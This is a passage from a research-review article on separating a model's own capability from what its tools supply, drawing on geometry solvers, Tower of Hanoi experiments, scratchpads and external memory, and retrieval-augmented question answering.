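| Full engine, points from AlphaGeometry's model | 25 |

The engine alone solves 14 of the 25 problems, so the model's contribution is at most 11. A fairer baseline is the engine with heuristics, which are rules that experts wrote for adding points in certain situations, because this version also lets the engine work with new points. Trinh and colleagues ran it on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing resources. It solved 4 of the 11 problems, which left 7 that seemed to need the model.

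### Stronger baselines

That estimate of seven depended on how hard people had tried to solve the problems without a model. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) returned to an algebraic technique from the 1970s in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*. Wu's method gives the points coordinates, writes the assumptions and the conclusion as polynomial equations, and checks whether the conclusion follows. If the triangle above has B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y), the assumption AB = AC reduces to x = 0, and the equality of the two angles reduces to xy = 0, which follows immediately without an auxiliary point.

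Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues later solved 15 with it, even though they could not translate four of the problems into their software. When they combined Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, they solved 21 on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem.

AlphaGeometry solves four more problems than this baseline, but that difference understates the model's contribution. Wu's method solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two systems together solve 27. The model-free combination solves 21 of those, so by this comparison, 6 of the model's original 11 problems still required its points.

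*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster engine that solved 15 of the 30 problems alone. With auxiliary points chosen at random, the engine solved 25. The paper credits AlphaGeometry with 24, excluding one published proof that assumes without justification that three points lie on a line.

Duan and colleagues then replaced most of the random choices with a heuristic and called the system HAGeo. It draws the figure using coordinates and looks for coincidences, such as a midpoint lying on a circle or three lines meeting at one point. It solved 28 of the 30 problems without a neural network, using up to 4,096 attempts at each.

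Measured by the number of problems solved, none of AlphaGeometry's original gain still requires the model. A problem-by-problem comparison gives nearly the same result, because HAGeo failed on only two problems. At most two of the problems that AlphaGeometry solved only with its model could therefore still require it.

Random points are the cleaner baseline, because HAGeo's heuristic contains some of its designers' knowledge of geometry. But neither result isolates the effect of replacing the model, because the engine changed too. The new engine is about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point, which the older one can't. When run alone, the new engine solved only one more problem than the old one, but speed probably matters more once extra points make each figure larger, because every run had to finish within 60 seconds.

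The set of thirty problems is also small, and most are fairly easy by olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues collected 409 more, which users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty, and tested random points and HAGeo with 2,048 attempts each.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
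| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

The lead of random points over AlphaGeometry comes entirely from the easier problems. To fit AlphaGeometry onto one machine, Duan and colleagues also had it keep only the 16 most promising lines of construction at each step, instead of the original 512. The full version would probably have solved more problems.

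The model does make the search more efficient. Trinh and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry still solved 21 of the 30 problems when it kept only eight lines of construction, under 2% of its usual search. According to *GenesisGeo* (2025), which describes another geometry system with a neural network, search without one can become inefficient as auxiliary points multiply the possibilities. HAGeo's results fit this, since it solved only 9 of the 65 problems rated 5 or above, even with 8,192 attempts. A good model may help more on those problems, but AlphaGeometry's results can't settle that, since it solved only two of them.

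The successor, AlphaGeometry2, solved all 30 problems, but that result doesn't settle the question either, because the system introduced several changes at once. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a faster engine, a more expressive formal language and a stronger language model.

### When the tool can't run alone

Most tools that language models use can't be scored on their own. A shell, which runs typed commands on a computer, does nothing until it is given a command, and choosing the commands is most of the task. Choosing them at random doesn't help, because there are more than 10^39 strings of 20 characters and nearly all of them are meaningless. Adding random points works in geometry because every properly formed construction is legal, the engine deduces the consequences, and a finished proof is easy to recognize.

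An evaluator can sometimes replace the model with something trivial. With a search engine, the evaluator could enter the question as the query and count how often the first result contains the answer. With a tool that offers a short menu of actions, picking actions at random is a reasonable baseline. People can also take the model's place, as in the internet-only arm of a biology trial described in a later section.

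The usual stand-in for a shell is a much weaker model with the same tool and harness. If the weak model does nearly as well as the strong one, the tool probably supplies most of the capability. If it does badly, the result is harder to interpret, because the weak model may be bad at using the tool. In the geometry experiments, the engine solved 15 problems when GPT-4 chose the auxiliary points, one more than it solved alone. This suggested that the engine could do little more without a specialized model. Random points later raised an engine's score from 15 to 25. That engine was faster and had thousands of attempts, so the two tests aren't equivalent, but an evaluator relying on the GPT-4 result would have badly underestimated the tool.

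Several weaker models are better than one for testing what a harness can do alone. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports five models' results on the 2026 IMO, each in its developer's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, the same harness for all five. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both. The weaker models never solved Problem 3 in 18 runs across the two kinds of harness. The harness alone therefore can't explain success on that problem, although a random policy would be a stricter test if anyone could devise one.

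### General models without an engine

AlphaGeometry's model could only propose points. Since then, general language models have learned to write whole olympiad proofs in ordinary language. In 2024, Google DeepMind still relied on formal tools at the IMO. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that experts translated the five problems outside pure geometry by hand into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaGeometry2 handled the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its systems together scored 28 of 42 points, which is the silver-medal standard.

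A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both scored 35 points, enough for gold, with proofs in natural language. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the IMO certified Google's result, while former medallists graded OpenAI's. Formal tools were still in use, and Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs of five of the six problems.

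Huawei and the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) each announced a perfect score of 42 at the 2026 IMO. The IMO officially graded both results, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026). Four other claims of 42 points, for systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, came from an investor's test in which AI agents did the grading. The two official scores provide little evidence about tools, because neither company had published full technical details when Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) appeared.

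A general model can now solve at least some olympiad geometry without the engine. The clearest evidence is a system made of three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes. It had no formal prover, external tools or internet access. Official graders gave it 30 points, one above the cutoff for gold, with full marks on Problem 2, the geometry problem. *MechGeo* (2026) describes another system, which translated the same problem into Lean and proved it with the help of computer algebra. Whether the engine supplies the capability therefore depends on how much computation is available. Nemotron generated about 707 million tokens to find its six submissions, while HAGeo solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests in under 20 seconds each, without a graphics processor, once someone had translated them into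 its formal language.

The engine also checks its own deductions, whereas Nemotron had to have its models grade one another's proofs. Those grades totaled roughly 32 points, two more than the official score, and the whole difference was on Problems 3 and 6. A second panel of models, which Moshkov and colleagues ran after the contest, also overrated the proofs of those two problems.

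## Tower of Hanoi, scratchpads and external memory

A memory tool, such as a file for notes, only returns what the model wrote, unlike a proof engine, which makes its own deductions. That is a reason to credit the model with everything the two achieve together, but the model may be unable to finish a long task without writing something down, just as most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. Whether such a model has the capability was part of a public dispute in June 2025 over a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi.

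### The puzzle and the collapse

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of N disks of different sizes on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player can solve it by moving the N − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to the third peg, and then moving the smaller disks on top of it. Moving N disks therefore takes twice as many moves as moving N − 1 disks, plus one, for a total of 2^N − 1.

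| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list the moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 |

The token figures assume ten tokens per move, an estimate Lawsen (2025) checked with OpenAI's tokenizer in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had no tools and had to list every move, which a simulator then checked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. With five disks, Claude's accuracy was nearly perfect. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts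 with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. As the puzzles approached this size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. This made no meaningful difference. They concluded that the models have trouble both finding a solution and carrying out exact steps.

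### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen, who wrote his reply largely with Claude Opus, first argued that the models had run out of tokens. He assumed that they had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that the models didn't do this, and he corrected the paper. By the corrected estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the list for eight disks uses only 4% of that.

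The corrected version argues instead that models choose to stop early. It cites an output in which a model writes that it will stop to avoid making the answer too long. But stopping early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves well before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 of 1,023. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen later said that his reply was a joke filled with errors. Many people had taken it seriously, and several groups have since tested its main claims.

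A more plausible explanation is that small errors add up, as they would if a model computed a hash in writing. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of getting all 31 moves right with five disks is 73%. With eight disks the chance is 8%, and with ten it is about 1 in 30,000. On average, the first mistake would come around move 100. A steady, low error rate would therefore look like a sudden collapse, which roughly fits the reported results.

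Shojaee and colleagues considered a version of this explanation. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with sampling turned off, so that it always picked the most likely token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can make mistakes even then, so errors may still be accumulating.

### What a short program shows

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to estimate the success rate reliably.

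The recursive solution appears in many programming textbooks, so a model can write the program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make this point when they explain why they allowed no tools. They compare a model that uses a program to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. A variant of the puzzle would be a better test of understanding. *The Tower of Hanoi and Finite Automata* (Allouche and Shallit, 2009) lists several, including a cyclic version in which disks can move around the pegs in only one direction. To write a correct program for an unfamiliar variant, a model would have to work out at least part of the method.

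The program is also much shorter than its output and, like Lin and Xu's loops, doesn't get longer as the problem grows. At 15 disks, the list of moves would take five times as many tokens as the models had, so it lies outside their feasible support. An interpreter that runs the program supplies the list. With eight disks, the list fits easily, and the interpreter mainly supplies reliability.

Both sides accept that the models know the algorithm, since giving it to them made no difference and they can write it as a program. They disagree about whether carrying it out by hand is part of reasoning. The Decoder also quotes Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher, who asks why the discussion should be limited to the model when even ordinary chatbots give it a code interpreter. His question matters for judging what a deployed system can do, but Apple was asking what the model can do without the interpreter.

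### Smaller requests and a board that keeps itself

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking for shorter answers would help. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one had ended. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and Gemini still began to fail at around eight. This is good evidence that output limits were not the whole problem. It doesn't rule out the accumulation of errors, because a solution in short pieces still needs every move to be right.

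They also had two copies of Gemini take turns, and the pair struggled with as few as four disks. The copies rarely made illegal moves but often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

The same paper corrects a mistake in Apple's original experiments. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but Shojaee and colleagues originally counted the models' answers as failures. They have since removed those cases. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so a puzzle's difficulty doesn't depend only on the length of its solution.

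Another possibility is that models lose track of where the disks are. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moves one disk. The tool blocks illegal moves and returns the new position, and the model also sees all its previous moves. This setup supplies the memory of the board and the rule-checking, so the model only has to choose the next move.

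Both models collapsed at a smaller number of disks with the tool than without it, so at some sizes the tool gap was negative. They got stuck in loops, returning to earlier positions and often repeating what they had done there. Su and colleagues suggest that a model that writes the whole list at once may be reciting a solution from its training data, which it can't do as easily one move at a time. The evidence is thin, however, because Su and colleagues ran each model only once and tested nothing larger than eight disks.

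### One move at a time, with votes

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, offer a possible reason why tracking the board didn't help. They separated mistakes in choosing a move from mistakes in writing down the position after it. On the Tower of Hanoi, most of the mistakes OpenAI's o4-mini made were in choosing moves, which a tool that tracks the disks can't fix. On Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, most were in writing down the position. If Claude and DeepSeek make similar mistakes, Su and colleagues tested their tool on a puzzle where it could help little.

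Pushkin and Abbé allowed no outside tools but gave the models a winning strategy in the prompt. Their basic method, atomic decomposition, makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains the strategy and the current position but none of the earlier moves, an extreme form of the context compaction that a later section discusses. The model writes the new position, and the harness stores it and passes it to the next call.

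On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini chose wrongly in at most 8% of its answers at any step, in puzzles of up to 12 disks. An error rate of 8% at every step would still be fatal over 255 moves, but voting can nearly remove it. Suppose the harness keeps asking until one answer is five votes ahead of any other. If each vote is wrong 8% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance that a wrong answer wins is at most

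1 / (1 + (0.92 / 0.08)^5) ≈ 1 / 200,000.

At that rate, a model would complete all 4,095 moves of the 12-disk puzzle about 98% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used this kind of voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

Voting fails when a model usually gets the same step wrong. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers have to swap sides along a single row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Most steps are easy for o4-mini, but in larger puzzles it gets a few of them wrong more than half the time. It often leaves out a checker when copying a long row of identical ones. Taking more votes on such a step makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and later calls can't correct the mistake because each is given only the current position.

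LEAD, the method for which the paper is named, lets the model reach a hard step from different starting points:

1. The harness asks for several independent answers from the current position. If they all agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves from the current position, and also from the position before it.
3. It rejects any sequence that contradicts the move already made.
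4. It counts each remaining sequence as a vote for the current move, and continues until one answer is three votes ahead.

This works because the model may get a step right on the way to a later one. On one step of a puzzle with 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when the harness prompted it for that step directly, and every time when it started two steps earlier.

With 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini never produced a complete solution using atomic decomposition, but it did so in 76% of runs using LEAD. LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with about 460,000 for the simpler method. The harness stored positions and counted votes, but the model chose every move, so most of this gain is elicited. The strategy in the prompt came from outside the model, though Shojaee and colleagues had found that a written algorithm made little difference on its own.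 Pushkin and Abbé also suggest numbering the checkers so the model no longer has to copy long rows of identical symbols. Like Norman's square of digits, this would make the same problem easier to read.

### Why writing things down adds power

In *Show Your Work*, Nye and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write the intermediate steps of a calculation in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. The models became much better at adding long numbers and predicting what Python programs would do. A scratchpad is usually part of the model's context window, so it is not a tool in the sense used here, but it helps for a reason that also applies to files and other external memory.

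Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer computes each new token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all positions in parallel, using only results from the layers below. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps that each depend on the previous one can be done in a single pass, however long the problem is. Once the model has written a token, that token becomes part of the input, and the next pass can build on it.

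Suppose a model has to decide whether the digits 1 0 1 1 0 1 contain an odd or an even number of 1s. It can use a scratchpad to write the answer so far after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even. To write each word, it needs only the previous word and the next digit. The same method works for a thousand digits, with one easy step per digit.

This task also has a shortcut, which is to count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd. In principle, a transformer can do that in a fixed number of layers, although it may be hard to train one that does. Tracking five different cups through a long series of swaps is harder because the order of the swaps matters, so counting them doesn't help. A model with a scratchpad can write down the new order of the cups after each swap, but nobody knows how a transformer without one could track the cups in a fixed number of layers, however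 long the series.

Computer scientists make this precise with complexity classes. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of components that grows at most polynomially with input length. Each component can check whether at least a set number of its inputs are on. NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each component takes only two inputs. Counting 1s is in TC⁰, while tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, but nobody has proved it.

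Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers directly, without writing out intermediate steps, can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng et al., 2023) applies this limit to evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a fixed prime. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers these problems directly would need a size that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size can solve them if it writes out the steps.

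*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the gain depends on the number of steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, which is enough to track the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

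They also don't explain why models collapse at eight disks. Allouche and Shallit survey ways to solve the Tower of Hanoi "with eyes closed", that is, without looking at the disks. One rule uses only the move number written in binary. The disk to move is one more than the number of zeros at the end, so move 4, which is 100 in binary, uses disk 3. Similar rules give the pegs. A single move therefore needs very little sequential computation if the model knows which move it is on. The full list of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks, but the list for eight disks is short enough to write out, so reliability is the likelier problem.

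### A universal computer with a small part for the model

The size of the context window limits how long a scratchpad inside it can be. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, asked what a model with fixed weights could do if an external memory removed this limit. He made Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a short table of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step it reads one symbol from the tape, and the table determines which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

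In this construction, the external memory holds the tape and the current state. A simple program fetches a prompt from the memory, passes it to the model and stores the reply. The machine Schuurmans chose has 15 states and two symbols, so the model only has to respond correctly to a small number of different prompts. Those responses are enough to run any program that a computer can run, given the right starting tape, because the machine is universal. He did not change the model's weights.

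By the definitions used here, the memory supplies storage that the model could not replace. A model with a fixed context window can distinguish only a finite number of texts, and no device with a finite number of states is universal, so the computation is impossible without the memory. Everything written on the tape after the computation starts does come from the model's replies, which supports the view that the memory only brings out what the model can do.

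The model also contributes less than the word "universal" suggests. It acts as a lookup table with 30 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol, and a few lines of ordinary code could replace it. As with the geometry engine, a tool-only baseline shows this, because the memory with a trivial program would be just as universal. So the proof shows how much a loop and a memory can do with a very simple component, and provides little evidence about the abilities of a large language model.

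A practical task may need far less storage than a universal computer. In the six-digit example, a file that holds the running answer replaces a single word that the model could easily have kept in its context window.

### Learning to use the memory

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied state-space models, which can store much less on their own. A state-space model reads text into a memory of fixed size, so it can process long texts with less computation than a transformer, which keeps all the earlier text available. The researchers wanted to know when such models achieve *length generalization*, the ability to learn from short problems and then solve much longer ones.

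The paper's first theorem shows that state-space models cannot, on their own, solve tasks where the number of possible answers keeps growing. A memory of 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible states, or about 10^301, while the sum of two 310-digit numbers has far more possible values. If the answer depends only on the model's state when it starts to write, the model can never produce most of those values. Writing longer reasoning first doesn't help, because the model has to store the reasoning in the same memory. A single tool call doesn't help either, because its output also has to fit there.

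The second theorem shows that the limit disappears if the model has suitable training data and can use an external memory any number of times. The memory works like the tape of a Turing machine, and the training examples show the machine running. The learning method in the proof records only what happened after each combination of state and symbol. Once the examples have covered nearly all the combinations that matter, the model can solve longer problems by reusing them. The data therefore contain the whole algorithm, while the tool provides the memory to run it.

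The experiments use neural networks rather than this idealized learner. For addition, Malach and colleagues gave the models a tool with two pointers that can read digits and move left or right. The training examples followed the school method of reading one digit from each number, writing the sum and the carry, and moving left. After training on numbers of up to five digits, a state-space model called Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers without error. Models trained without the tool, or with only one call to it, showed little or no length generalization.

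The improvement was smaller on the Tower of Hanoi. A Mamba model trained on up to eight disks solved 49% of 12-disk puzzles, whose solutions are 16 times as long. This was the best of ten training runs with different random starting values, so a typical run probably did worse.

The researchers also trained Pythia, a transformer, on the same examples with the same tool. It solved every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, but its accuracy never exceeded 5% on larger ones. After training on five-digit addition, it failed to extend the method to much longer numbers. Transformers that write out their steps are in theory more powerful than state-space models that do the same, but transformers often do badly on texts longer than those they saw in training, and the memory tool didn't fix that. A test with Pythia alone would have underestimated the tool, just as a test with only GPT-4 choosing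 points would have underestimated the geometry engine.

How a model learns to use its tools also matters. In a more realistic test, Malach and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to fix a bug that spread across several files of code. One version learned from an agent that read all the files at once and then wrote all its changes. The other learned from an agent that ran the code, fixed a few files and repeated this until the errors were gone. They trained both on projects with up to 16 files. On larger projects, the version that learned to work in small steps kept much more of its accuracy, while the other failed.

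## Search: added knowledge or better reasoning

Unlike a memory tool, which returns what the model wrote, a search engine returns what other people wrote. The most obvious explanation for a gain from search is therefore that it supplied facts the model lacked. A page on the subject may also help the model produce a fact it knows but fails to give when asked directly. If that happens often, text that contains no new facts should help as well. Researchers have tested this by giving models passages the models wrote themselves, and even randomly chosen documents.

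### How retrieval augmentation works

In retrieval-augmented generation, often shortened to RAG, the harness looks up text and puts it in front of the model. The basic version has four steps:

1. Someone splits a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, into short passages.
2. A program called a retriever scores every passage against the question. Some retrievers, such as BM25, compare the words that the question and the passage share. Others, such as Contriever, use a neural network to turn both into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are.
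3. The harness copies the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model reads the prompt and writes an answer.

The model doesn't choose what to look up in this version, unlike a search agent, which writes its own queries, opens pages, and searches again if it needs more.

### Handing over the decisive document

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, measured how much a model improves when given exactly the right passage. They used 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a short answer in Wikipedia. The models were small and from 2023, so the scores are now out of date.

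| Model | Question only | With the decisive passage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.2% | 56.4% | 45.2 |
| Phi-2 | 4.9% | 44.4% | 39.5 |
| Falcon | 10.8% | 43.3% | 32.5 |
| MPT | 12.1% | 21.5% | 9.4 |

These gains are good evidence that the passage supplied facts. But all four models got the same facts, and MPT gained much less than the others, so the gain also depends on how well a model reads. For example, one question was who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. According to the passage, Han Solo won it from Lando Calrissian, but the model still answered "Han Solo".

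With a real retriever, the gains were much smaller. The first passage that BM25 found contained an accepted answer for 29.7% of the test questions, which serves as a tool-only baseline for search. Llama 2 answered only 20.1% correctly when given that passage. The baseline is generous, since an answer can appear in a passage by accident, but the gap suggests that Llama 2 failed to use much of what the retriever found. Irrelevant text also lowered accuracy when it was on the right subject: Llama 2's score fell from 56.4% to 42.8% when the decisive passage was accompanied by one that lacked the answer.

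### Correct answers from insufficient text

A passage can mention the people a question is about without containing enough information to answer it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. For the question of which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so an evaluator can apply it without an answer key.

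Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort questions by this definition, after checking that it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. They tested several models from 2024 on three sets of questions. The strongest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. If search only supplied facts, the models should rarely have succeeded when the facts were missing.

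Some of these answers were lucky guesses, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has even odds of being right. In other cases, the retrieved text supplied one fact needed for the answer and the model supplied the next from memory. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to supply the role from memory.

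Joren and colleagues think that most of these successes come from what the models already knew. Yet many correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without retrieved text. Both can be true if a single closed-book attempt misses much of what a model knows, or if partial information is often enough to help it answer.

A closed-book score can also be low because the model declines to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieved text, but on only 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Abstentions score zero, so subtracting Gemini's closed-book score from its score with retrieval would credit the retriever with every correct answer, including any that Gemini could have given without it.

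### Passages the model writes itself

The clearest evidence for elicitation comes from an experiment without a retriever. In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) asked InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, to write a background document about a question. They then had the same model answer the question using that document. For comparison, they also had it answer with no document and with text from a Google search.

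| Test | Question only | Own passage | Text from Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 20.9% | 28.0% | 28.8% |
| TriviaQA | 57.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| WebQuestions | 18.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% |

The model's own passage raised its score by an average of 4.9 points (the paper's text gives 6.9, which doesn't match its table), while Google search raised it by 3.7. The model's own passage added no outside information, so the whole gain from it was elicited. Yu and colleagues suggest that writing a document is closer to the model's original training than answering a question is, so it makes better use of what the model has stored.

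The two methods may help with different questions, so we can't conclude that Google's gain was elicited too. Yu and colleagues found some evidence of this difference when they trained smaller models to answer from ten documents. Combining retrieved and self-written documents raised the average score 5.7 points above retrieved documents alone and 4.4 points above self-written ones alone, so each kind contributed something the other lacked. The self-written documents did worst on Natural Questions, where many answers change over time. A model may also invent facts when it writes its own background.

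The experiment shows that a direct answer is a poor baseline for measuring what search adds. The model should at least be allowed to write down what it knows before answering. Current reasoning models do this by default, so their scores without search probably include much of the gain that Yu and colleagues found.

### Do random documents help?

Cuconasu and colleagues placed random Wikipedia passages before the passage containing the answer, expecting scores to fall. A single random passage lowered Llama 2's score from 56.4% to 48.6%, but fourteen raised it to 58.6%. MPT's score rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four, while Falcon's fell however many they added. Random text helped more when they replaced the passage containing the answer with passages from a retriever, in one case raising Llama 2's score from 18.7% to 25.3%. Strings of random words also helped.

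Random text can't supply the answer, so any gain from adding it must come from capability the model already had. It serves as a control, like the dummy tool discussed in a later section. Cuconasu and colleagues speculated that the extra text keeps the model from concentrating its attention too narrowly.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the result and found a more mundane explanation. The original prompt told models to answer in at most five tokens, or to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, and the harness cut off every response after 15 tokens. The prompt also did not use the conversation format that some of the models were trained on. Many of the wrong answers were cut off partway through, or said "NO-RES" when a document did contain the answer.

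The clearest case is Llama 3, which scored 14.6% with only the decisive passage and 68.7% with twelve random passages added. Mazuryk and colleagues read its responses and found that 73.6% were filler, such as a row of underscores followed by the five-token instruction repeated. They then used the proper conversation format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the two troublesome instructions.

| Model | Original prompt, decisive passage only | Original prompt, 14 random passages added | Revised prompt, decisive passage only | Revised prompt, 14 random passages added |
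|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

With the revised prompt, random passages no longer helped any of the five models. Results with a second revised prompt were more mixed, with Qwen2.5 gaining about two points from random passages and Llama 2 losing five. The results show no general benefit from random passages.

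The random passages raised Llama 3's score by more than 50 points without adding any new facts. They elicited a normal response to an awkward prompt, but a clear prompt did this better. The revised prompt also raised Llama 2's score by 20 points with the same passage. If Cuconasu and colleagues' closed-book test had the same limits on length, Llama 2 could probably have answered more than 11.2% of the questions without the passage, and the passage supplied somewhat less than the 45-point gain suggests.

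### Practising with a pretend search engine

Searching well is a skill, and a model can apparently learn it without a search engine. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to search, with a second language model in place of Google. Whenever the model in training wrote a query, the second model made up five short documents. Sun and colleagues had fine-tuned the second model on real search results so that changing a word in its prompt made the documents useful or useless. They made the task harder during training by increasing the share of useless documents.

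In the final tests, every model that searched used Google. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged 40.9% across seven sets of questions after practising with the pretend search engine and 39.5% after practising with Google. So the model could learn when to search and how to read the results by practising on documents that another model had invented.

This is weaker evidence for elicitation than it may seem. The prompt gave the pretend search engine the correct answer to each training question, so its documents could contain facts that neither model knew. And because the trained models used Google in the tests, Google could still supply the facts they needed there. A comparison with models that Sun and colleagues trained to reason without searching shows how much search contributed. These are the scores of the instruction-tuned version of the same model:

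| | Without search | With Google |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 25.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 38.2% |

The model trained with Google scored 38.2%, and the one trained with the simulated search engine scored 39.1%. Search alone added 10.3 points and training alone added 10.5. Together they added 23, about 2 more than the sum, so search and training mostly helped independently on these questions. Many of the questions need only one or two facts, so even an untrained model can benefit from a page that contains them.

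### BrowseComp: when neither part is enough

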